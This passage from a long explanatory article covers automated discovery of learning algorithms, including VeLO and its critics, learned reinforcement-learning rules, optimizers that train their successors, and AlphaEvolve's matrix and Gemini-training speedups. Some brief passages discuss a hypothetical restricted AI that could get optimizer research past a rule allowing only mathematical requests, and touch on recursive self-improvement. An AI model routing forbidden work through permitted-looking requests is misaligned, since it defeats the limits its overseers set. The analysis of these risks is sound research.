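Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the random changes and $K$ is the number of pairs. The average points in the direction that increases the loss, so meta-training moves $\theta$ the opposite way. Averaging also smooths the outer loss, which can change sharply after a tiny change in $\theta$. But the estimate is noisy and requires many training runs. Metz and colleagues meta-trained the 2020 optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, using 1,024 processors in parallel.

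A later variant, persistent evolution strategies, updates $\theta$ after each short segment of a run. It keeps track of the random changes from earlier segments, which removes the bias of short runs but makes the estimate even noisier. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues instead trained every model to completion for every estimate, which partly explains why VeLO took so much compute to train.

### VeLO and the test of its claims

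VeLO's meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips in several parts of the world. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the compute used at roughly ten times that used to train GPT-3. Metz and colleagues generated the tasks by choosing a model type, dataset, loss and size at random. The models included image classifiers, small language models, autoencoders (which compress data and restore it) and other learned optimizers. They sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones, and made the tasks longer and larger as meta-training went on.

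With no tuning, VeLO was faster than Adam on all 83 new test tasks, although Adam's learning rate was tuned for each one. Each task took less than an hour on one chip. VeLO was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks and more than sixteen times as fast on 14%. It also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on over 85% of the tasks.

In a further test, close to what the restricted AI would request, VeLO trained a model to predict the energies of inorganic crystals from the Materials Project. It reached a lower training loss in 46,000 steps than the hand-tuned optimizer did in 184,000. An optimizer like this would suit a customer who doesn't know what a learning rate is. But on runs of 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than the hand-tuned optimizer and worse than it had on shorter runs.

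Metz and colleagues reported other failures. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it did worse than an untuned Adafactor given a quarter as many examples per step. Even on a 100-million-parameter language model, many runs diverged until the team added weight decay. VeLO also did poorly at reinforcement learning. When the team used it to continue training a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss rose sharply and immediately. This is a serious handicap because much work now consists of fine-tuning existing models.

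In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) disputed even the claims about ordinary tasks. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers with default settings on four standard workloads. VeLO was not consistently better, and it didn't reach target losses faster. On ImageNet its final training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam, but on a task with molecular graphs it had the lowest training loss of the six.

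Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO's performance depends a great deal on the number of steps the user tells it to expect, which must be set before the run. When they gave it the number that fitted the full time budget, it missed the training target for predicting clicks on advertisements but hit the one for molecular graphs. With three quarters of that number, it hit the click target but missed the molecular one.

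The two teams' results can be reconciled because the 83 tasks, unlike the standard workloads, resembled VeLO's training tasks. Metz and colleagues had also tested VeLO on such workloads, but only against Adam, and different optimizers tend to perform best on different workloads. The results still count against VeLO, because meta-training is worthwhile only if the optimizer saves enough compute on new tasks to offset the compute used in meta-training, and Rezk and colleagues found little sign of savings on tasks unlike the training tasks.

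### Learning less, at lower cost

Two follow-ups, μLO in 2024 and Celo in 2025, aimed to make meta-training use much less compute. Celo's meta-training took 24 GPU-hours. According to Moudgil and colleagues, however, Celo failed on large models because it also learned a step-size schedule, and a schedule that suits small tasks does not carry over to large ones.

Celo2, its successor, relies on the user to set the step size. The learned network outputs a change for every weight in a matrix, and a fixed formula then rescales the whole set of changes to a standard size. Celo2 also applies Muon's evening-out step to most matrices and uses Adam for some of the remaining parameters. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images and runs of at most 2,000 steps. The resulting rule trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than the models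 in those tasks. It did better than AdamW and VeLO and was competitive with Muon.

The win over AdamW may be partly due to light tuning. Moudgil and colleagues generally tried only seven learning rates for each optimizer, a much smaller search than Wen and colleagues ran.

In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) write that learned optimizers often still cannot compete with hand-designed ones, which they attribute to meta-training on short runs. Their method shifts compute to the longer runs where an optimizer fails. It takes less than seven hours on an H100 GPU and improved the learned optimizers they tested.

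*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports the example that needed the least compute, an optimizer meta-trained for 0.87 GPU-hours on runs of 160 steps. By comparison, tuning AdamW for a single image task took 7.52 GPU-hours. The learned optimizer matched Adam on BERT-Base, a language model about 10,000 times larger than the models it was trained on, but only when Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer.

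These optimizers generalize further than VeLO partly because less of them is learned. Researchers set the step size themselves, added a step from Muon, and used Adam for the layers that didn't suit the learned rule. A model developer could now afford to meta-train an optimizer for a single project, but most of what makes it work on large models would still come from human research.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

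Reinforcement learning may have more to gain from learned rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the field often adapts its algorithms from other kinds of machine learning, although they suit it poorly. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) presented an early rule that was learned in a few toy environments and still worked on a number of Atari games. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took the same approach with far more compute and much harder environments.

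*Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's detailed summary of that article, sets out the design. In each situation, an agent outputs a policy $\pi$, which gives every possible action a probability. It also outputs two lists of numbers, $y$ and $z$, that have no set meaning. The rule network reads a short stretch of the agent's outputs and rewards, along with signals that mark the end of a game. It works backwards from the end of the stretch, so what it computes for each moment can reflect what happened next. It then outputs targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent's weights $w$ change so as to bring its outputs closer to them:

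$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat\pi, \pi_w) + D(\hat y, y_w) + D(\hat z, z_w) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}\big]$$

$D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ covers more conventional predictions, such as the value of each action. The rule network does not receive the screen as input, which helps explain how one rule can train agents for games that look nothing alike.

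Because nobody fixed the meaning of $y$ and $z$, meta-training could determine what agents should learn to predict. Under the finished rule, $y$ and $z$ often spiked shortly before large rewards. They also carried information about how random the agent's policy would soon be.

To train the rule, Oh and colleagues let a large population of agents learn at the same time, each in its own environment and all with the same rule network. The chain rule then connects the rule's weights $\theta$ to the agents' expected reward $J$:

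$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\theta w)\,(\nabla_w J)\big]$$

The first term measures how the rule affects an agent's weights, and the second measures how those weights affect reward. Unlike VeLO's designers, Oh and colleagues differentiated through training, but only through a limited window of updates.

Disco57, one of two discovered rules, came from training 128 agents on 57 Atari games, which took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores. Its typical score on those games was 13.86, on a scale where a human player scores 1, higher than the published hand-designed rules. Because it was trained on these games, its results on other games are better evidence of its generality. It beat existing published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In the dungeon game NetHack, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without the custom rewards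 or subtasks that people often add.

Researchers trained Disco103 using 206 agents and added ProcGen and a set of 3D environments to the training mix. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the article's main comparison. Agents using Disco103 reached human level in Crafter, a survival game that neither rule had trained on. More varied training environments seem to produce a better rule, though Disco103 also used almost twice as much compute as Disco57.

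Disco103 did less well in a small independent test. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents on six tasks and compared them with agents trained by DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm. The Disco103 agents did better on two of the tasks. On Breakout they averaged 1.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the DQN agents. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than those of Oh and colleagues, had far less time to learn, and read the games' memory instead of the screen, so the test is stronger evidence that the rule has limits than that the original results were wrong.

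Gaspard's main experiment tested whether a rule needs human-designed games to learn from. He generated sixteen games from random neural networks and trained a new rule on them for about 616 GPU-hours. Agents learned better with this rule than with an untrained one on all 26 games in the study, including the six designed by humans, but the rule never matched DQN on those six. He did only one meta-training run, so it is hard to know how reliable the result is. If it replicates, a model-builder could produce some of its own practice tasks instead of waiting for customers to supply them.

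### Learned optimizers that train their successors

A learned optimizer is a neural network that trains other neural networks, so it could in principle train its own replacement. Metz and colleagues tried this in 2020. Their optimizer trained new learned optimizers about as well as Adam did over 10,000 outer steps, but its performance got worse beyond that point.

A year later, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) removed Adam from the process altogether. Ten learned optimizers started with random weights and trained one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. There was little progress for days because the optimizers could not yet train anything well, including each other. Progress sped up as they improved.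 After ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, the best ones beat Adam on the kinds of task they had trained on, even when Adam's learning rate was tuned for each task.

This was a narrow form of recursive self-improvement. The improver itself got better, which never happened in AutoML-Zero, but people had chosen the tasks, the network design and the rule for picking winners, and all three were fixed.

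Metz and colleagues tried to repeat this with VeLO, but when they used it to train a new optimizer of the same design, the loss fell at first and then diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO did make steady progress when training an optimizer with an older, simpler design. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet feasible because training an optimizer differs too much from VeLO's usual tasks. Some of VeLO's training tasks had involved learned optimizers, but this was evidently not enough.

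### Reading a rule and testing it

Lion's formula is short enough to work through by hand, but VeLO's rule is spread across the weights of a network, so Metz and colleagues had to study it as a black box. They found, for instance, that its step sizes could differ by a factor of a million between matrices of the same model. They did not see a difference this large in any of the hand-designed optimizers they examined.

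A simple experiment from 2020 shows how such tests can reveal a preference that nobody put there. Metz and colleagues had their optimizer minimise

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2,$$

which is zero wherever $x = y$. Adam went to the nearest such point. The learned optimizer also drifted along the line toward $(0,0)$, as if large weights carried a penalty. That habit is harmless and often useful, but the team had no good way to find out what other habits the optimizer had picked up. They mention a worry that learned optimizers could make advanced AI drift from its creators' aims, though they saw no immediate danger in their own.

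Researchers can sometimes identify the rules stored in a learned optimizer's network. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and Metz (2020) examined optimizers that were each trained on one of four tasks, and found familiar techniques in them, including momentum, limits on large gradients and learning-rate schedules. VeLO, however, was trained on a vast range of tasks.

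Outside tests can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used Disco103 to train an agent whose teammate was also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent was paired with the untrained version of its teammate, the score was 0.12 lower than before training, which showed that the teammate's progress had hidden the agent's decline.

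Short tests can also miss problems with a learned optimizer. On the crystal-energy task, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, and the problem appeared only in longer runs. Lion's three lines do not refer to the length of the run, which anyone can check by reading them.

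## Language models that write and test algorithms

Nearly all of AutoML-Zero's random changes were useless. A language model has learned from a lot of code and research, so the changes it proposes are far more likely to work than random ones. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an evolutionary search around such models. The search produces ordinary code, which people can read more easily than the weights of a learned optimizer. It can work on any problem where a program can score the answers. It found its best-known result, which is in pure mathematics, by redesigning a machine learning method.

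### The AlphaEvolve loop

A person first supplies a program that runs, even if it performs poorly, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The person also writes the evaluator, which may return several scores, and can add background such as equations or research papers. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the editable blocks contain an image classifier's neural network and training settings, and the evaluator measures how well the classifier works.

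In each round, the system draws one program from a database to improve and others as inspiration, then puts their code and scores into a prompt. In the classifier example, the prompt includes an earlier program with 79.6% accuracy and the current one with 86.2%.

A language model then proposes an edit, usually as passages to find and the text to replace them with. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and produced many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. In the example, the edit increases the number of main blocks in the network from three to six and replaces Adam with AdamW, on the grounds that AdamW is generally better.

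The evaluator puts the new program through increasingly difficult tests, as in the search for Lion, starting with a small one to filter out faulty programs. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity.

Finally, the program and its scores go into the database. If the database kept only the top scorers, the search could get stuck on small variations of one idea, so the database combines two older techniques for preserving variety. One sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind, and the other lets several populations evolve mostly separately.

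The search needs only thousands of samples from the language models, so it can use about 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. This is about 300 times as much as in the search for Lion, which tested each candidate for 20 minutes on one chip. With that much compute for each test, a builder could try out learning algorithms on much larger models.

The language model can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate database. A small part of the system making the improvements therefore changes during a run, although the model's weights do not.

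Novikov and colleagues tested the value of each part by switching it off. On the matrix problem described below, they tried five reduced versions:

- starting every edit from the original program, with no evolution
- leaving the background information out of the prompt
- keeping the prompt instructions fixed
- allowing changes only to the loss function
- using only a small language model

Each version's average over three runs was significantly worse than the full system's. Removing evolution or background information also worsened results on a second problem, the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping.

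### A mathematical problem solved by redesigning a training method

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The top right entry of the product, for example, is $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$, which Strassen's method computes as

$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) + (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}.$$

This still takes two multiplications, but each result also helps to compute another entry, which saves one multiplication over the whole matrix. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying the method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer than 49 multiplications for ordinary real or complex numbers.

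All such methods have the same form:

$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

$L_s(A)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $A$, and $R_s(B)$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $B$. The method multiplies these two numbers, and the matrix $P_s$ sets how much of the result goes into each entry of the answer. The method uses $r$ of these multiplications, so with $r = 48$ there are 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights to find.

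One way to find the weights is to treat them like the parameters of a model and use gradient descent to bring the formula closer to correct multiplication. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that does this. The evaluator ran each evolved version on several matrix sizes and from several random starts. It scored each version by the fewest multiplications that version reached and how often it reached them. It also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers to make sure solutions were exact.

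After 15 mutations, the training procedure looked quite different.

| Part | Starting program | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW |
| Initial values | Random | Random, with the scale cut to a fifth |
| Noise | None | Added to the weights after each step, and to the target |
| Limits on the weights | None | A soft limit that tightens and loosens every 2,000 steps |
| Loss | Distance from correct multiplication | Also penalises large weights and weights far from whole or half numbers |
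| Settings to tune | 2 | 13 |

The penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers starts at zero and grows during training, so the weights can move freely at first and later settle on values that rounding barely changes. The evolved loss also replaces some weights with random values to encourage exploration, a step labeled "hallucination" in the code.

The search found a method that multiplies 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The search also improved on the best known methods for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. For example, its method for multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-6 matrix uses 90 multiplications instead of 93.

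The goal was purely mathematical, but the system reached it by changing an optimizer, initial values, noise and a loss function, which are all parts of a learning algorithm. A rule that let a restricted AI request only mathematical work would not have blocked this request. The AI could have made it without knowing what an optimizer is, provided that the builder supplied the starting program.

This example supports only limited conclusions, because people had already chosen to treat the problem as machine learning when they wrote the starting program. The evolved procedure is also specialised, since pushing values toward whole and half numbers would be of little use in training a language model.

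### The record since 2025

The record for 4-by-4 matrices is still 48 multiplications, but it now covers more cases. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when both matrices contain only real ones. Davis (2025) pointed out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that a complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method might need as many as 144 real multiplications. The same month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* with an equivalent method that uses only rational weights.

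*Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of a Université de Lille catalogue of such methods, gives 48 as the lowest known number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method that uses 47 as an unsolved problem. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

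*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* objects that a trick Winograd published in 1968 already gave 48. The trick replaces two multiplications with one and some corrections:

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

Each correction depends on only one of the matrices, so a whole row or column can share it. For 4-by-4 matrices, this takes 32 multiplications plus 16 for the corrections. But the trick works only if $xy = yx$, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices. So unlike Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods, it can't be applied to blocks of a larger matrix.

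Saving one multiplication in 49 has little practical value so far, because these methods also need many additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of additions and other fast operations from 315 to 204. Based on the leading terms of the operation-count formulas, this version needs fewer operations than a standard refinement of Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about a million rows. The threshold falls to about 4,500 rows for more elaborate versions of both methods, which first re-encode the matrices.

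When the 48-multiplication method is applied to blocks within blocks, the work of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices grows as $n^{2.79}$. In 2026 OpenAI published a method whose work grows as $n^{9/4}$, or $n^{2.25}$, which is far better in theory for very large matrices. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, though a computer has checked only part of it. If the proof holds, it would overturn the old conjecture that matrix multiplication takes barely more work than writing the matrices down, as *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains.

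The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced most of the collection that includes this proof, and that the proof will not make existing chips faster. The proof would set a minimum of $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications, rounded up. For 4-by-4 matrices that minimum is only 12, so a method with 47 multiplications may still exist.

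### From FunSearch to a commercial service

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which DeepMind announced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines, and each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, and it benefits from stronger language models. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Davis, who doubted the importance of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results, called this drop remarkable.

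Outsiders could not use AlphaEvolve at first, but Asankhaya Sharma had released an open version, OpenEvolve, by June 2025. ShinkaEvolve, designed to need fewer samples, followed in September. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

Google offered AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025) and to all of them in July 2026. A customer provides a baseline algorithm and goals, and the system searches for something better (Beyer, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, 2026). *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists the training architecture of a large AI model among the things that are hard to optimise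 by hand. Google has used the system to speed up the training of Gemini, and customers who can write an evaluator can now buy access to it for similar work.

### How much evolution adds

Evolution clearly helped in the tests by Novikov and colleagues, but later studies of the open systems found less benefit. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. One asks a language model for many programs and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, each time showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores.

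Plain sampling, sampling in rounds and ShinkaEvolve each had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Sampling in rounds also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, however, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres, and none of the $20 searches exceeded 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so it is hard to tell how much of that gap is due to its evolutionary search.

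The problem's formulation mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three cheap searches improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all three cheap searches reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Expert hints in the prompt also had a large effect. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

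One weakness of this comparison is that Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how misleading single runs can be, using three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination. On a task about sending data between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last on expected score for a single run but first when they kept the best of 40 runs. On another task, EvoX stopped benefiting from more steps after 60, and the remaining computation would have been better used on new runs. These results mainly compare evolutionary methods with one another, so they don't show whether plain sampling is just as good.

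Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined the code from 121 runs of four open systems on mathematical and programming problems, with 100 steps per run. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same chain of programs. This share rose during almost every run.

The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise the score. To see how much of the progress came from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numbers without changing their structure, using a conventional optimization method and only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run, so the later steps had apparently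 added little that ordinary tuning could not.

They also reran the prompts behind 36 of the breakthroughs ten times each. The language model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. A good part of the gain therefore came from the prompt, including the earlier programs in it, rather than from one lucky sample. This is some evidence that building on earlier work helps, even if the search wastes many steps.

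Evolution may matter more in long searches, where one improvement makes the next possible. The winning programs in the mathematical runs were typically only six edits from the starting program, compared with 15 mutations in AlphaEvolve's matrix example. To know for certain, someone would have to test the simple methods with a budget as large as AlphaEvolve's. At small budgets, though, developers need little more than a good language model, an evaluator and a well-chosen problem.

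Choosing and describing the problem well takes expertise. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it evolve programs that search for a solution within a fixed time limit, so one slow call to a language model could produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates. On one easier problem, AlphaEvolve beat the published record for a few dollars using a cheap language model.

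Setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average, but experts in the problem always got much better results than other users. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a better construction after being told only that one existed. Refining the goal takes much longer than writing a first version. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, reports that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and scores led to valid solutions.

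A restricted AI with a good knowledge of chemistry could do much of this work for a chemistry problem. It could choose the measure of success, detect results that make no chemical sense, and suggest where to look next, while the builder handled the machine learning.

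## Speedups to the training of the models that run the search

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose its edits, and one of the first jobs Google gave it was to make Gemini faster to train. The system found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication, not a new learning algorithm, and Gemini's training time fell by about 1% after Google adopted it. Other companies have since reported much larger numbers, but they measured different things, sometimes against weaker baselines.

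### Cutting a matrix into tiles

An AI chip has a large memory that it reads slowly and a small one, close to the arithmetic units, that it reads fast. Suppose it multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications, each using one number from each matrix. If the chip fetched both numbers from the large memory every time, it would make about 137 billion reads, and the arithmetic units would spend most of their time waiting. Nearly all the reads would be repeats, because the two matrices together hold only 34 million numbers.

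Kernels avoid most of the repeats by tiling, which means cutting the matrices into rectangular blocks called tiles. The kernel copies one tile from each matrix into the fast memory, does all the multiplications that involve only those two tiles, adds the results to a tile of the answer, and moves to the next pair.

Let the first matrix have $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and the second $n$ rows and $p$ columns. If the tiles measure $M$ by $N$ in the first and $N$ by $P$ in the second, the kernel reads each number in the first matrix $p/P$ times and each number in the second $m/M$ times. In total it makes

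$$mnp\left(\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{P}\right)$$

reads, and the fast memory must have room for $MN + NP + MP$ numbers. With tiles of 128 by 128, the example takes 1.1 billion reads instead of 137 billion, and the three tiles contain 49,152 numbers.

Larger tiles save more reads, until the fast memory is full. But the best tile dimensions also depend on the shape of the matrices. If the first matrix has only 64 rows, a tile with 128 rows is half empty, and a kernel that pads it with zeros wastes half its arithmetic. Tiles with 64 rows fit exactly and leave room for a larger $P$.

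The formula is also too simple for a real chip. Novikov and colleagues list other factors that a good rule must account for, including the shapes the chip's multiplication unit handles best, the memory neighbouring operations need, and any extra operations engineers have merged into the kernel.

### The search for a tiling rule

Engineers usually choose tiles either by timing many options for each shape and keeping the fastest, or by writing a rule that picks tiles for any shape. They have to repeat the timing whenever a researcher changes the shape, and writing the rule takes deep knowledge of the chip.

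Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the rule. Each candidate was code that chose the tile sizes for a given shape, and the evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs. A bad rule could make the kernel slow but not wrong, because the rule only decided how to divide the work. The team collected the shapes automatically from the kernel's users. They used half of the shapes to guide the search and the other half to test the rule on shapes it had not evolved on.

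The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, which is a demanding baseline. Novikov and colleagues average the 23% over all kernels and do not give a separate figure for the test shapes. Google put the rule into production, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%.

The search also saved engineering time. Novikov and colleagues wrote in their announcement that it replaced weeks of expert effort with days of automated experiments. In their white paper, dated two days later, they wrote "several months" instead of weeks. Either way, the saving in labour was much larger than the saving in computation.

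### From 23% to 1%

The two published figures give a rough idea of how much of the training time the kernel took. Let $f$ be its share before the change. If "23% faster" means that its running time is divided by 1.23, the saving is

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.187f.$$

For this to equal 1% of the total, $f$ must be about 5.3%. Doubling the kernel's speed would have saved about 2.7% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

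Google has not published the share, so it is inferred here and depends on how the figures are read. If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, the share is 4.3%. If the 1% was rounded from a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share could be between 2.7% and 8%. The calculation also assumes that nothing else on the chip runs at the same time as the kernel.

A share of around 5% is small, given that most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Presumably the training code contains many other kernels that this search did not change. Making every part of training 1.23 times as fast would cut the time by 19%. The achievable reduction is probably smaller, because part of the time goes to moving data between chips, which better tiles would not speed up, and because engineers probably started with a kernel where they expected a large gain.

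Gemini models proposed the rule and Gemini's training now uses it, so the result did feed back into the models that produced it. But the rule cannot by itself make Gemini better at proposing rules. It lets Google train the same model for 1% less, which helps the search only if Google spends the savings on a better model or a longer search.

### Attention, scheduling and a circuit

AlphaEvolve's largest speedup at Google was to code that runs a model for users, not to code that trains one. Novikov and colleagues worked on a version of FlashAttention, a widely used GPU kernel for attention, the operation with which a language model relates each token to the others. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that a compiler had produced while translating this kernel into instructions for the chip. People rarely edit such code, partly because the compiler has already optimised it heavily.

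Compared with the compiler's own output, the edited kernel ran up to 32.5% faster, and the steps that prepare its input and process its output ran 15% faster. Unlike a tiling rule, an edit to this code could have changed the answers, so the system compared each edited version with the original on random inputs during the search. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

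Another search dealt with Google's data centres, where a program named Borg assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs even if many of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. If the job would take a share $u$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $v$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

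$$-\left(u + v + \frac{v}{u} + \frac{u}{v}\right),$$

and the highest score wins. The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they are not. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3. One with 4 cores and 64 GB free scores −4.875, so the job goes to the first machine, which still has equal shares of both left.

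The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. On recent workloads that the search had not seen, the rule beat the one already in use, so Google adopted it everywhere. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year. Measurements after the rollout, which are better evidence than simulation alone, showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. But the rule balances ordinary processors against memory, so the recovered capacity may not be the kind used to train large models.

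Google also used AlphaEvolve in chip design, on an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, design tools used later in the process independently detected the same redundancy, so the finished chip might have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

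### Chips and compilers since 2025

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs. They also reported that it took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to discard when a cache, a small fast memory, is full, while an earlier human effort took months. They did not publish how much faster or smaller the new chips are. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reports that Anthropic has also begun using its models to help design chips.

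There are better numbers for compilers. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite rules inside LLVM, a compiler that people have improved by hand for decades. One of these rules determines when to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code, which saves the overhead of the call but can make the program larger.

The search started from a rule that never copied anything. After a day and a half, it had produced a 143-line rule that made one of Google's search programs 5.23% smaller than LLVM's 2,115-line rule did. In another version of the experiment, the language model wrote the logic and a conventional tuning program chose the numerical settings. That version reached a 5% reduction in about five hours and cut the share of invalid candidates from over 65% to 13%. This fits the evidence from Pelleriti and colleagues that ordinary tuning can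 replace many of a language model's edits.

Making programs faster was harder. The test program was itself a compiler, and a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro plateaued at 2.4% slower than LLVM's mature, hand-tuned rule. A search with the newer Gemini 3 Pro, starting from scratch, had still not beaten the rule after about a week. The search beat it only when Gemini 3 Pro continued from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best result, and then by just 0.61%.

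Chen, Novikov and colleagues also evolved rules for XLA, the compiler Google uses for neural networks. In one task, the compiler must choose among equivalent ways to write a computation. A formula estimated that the evolved rule's choices would take 7% fewer computing resources than those of hand-designed rules. In another task, the compiler must divide a model's work among many chips. After a week of evolution on five practice problems, the rule was tested on twenty hidden problems and did about as well as the top entries in a public contest. Both results are preliminary, and neither is a measured reduction in training time.

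### Kernels at Meta

*KernelEvolve* (Meta's KernelEvolve Team, 2025) reports the largest speedups, with kernels up to 17 times as fast as versions written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. The system also wrote kernels for 160 operations on each of three kinds of chip, from NVIDIA, AMD and Meta, and all 480 passed the team's correctness tests.

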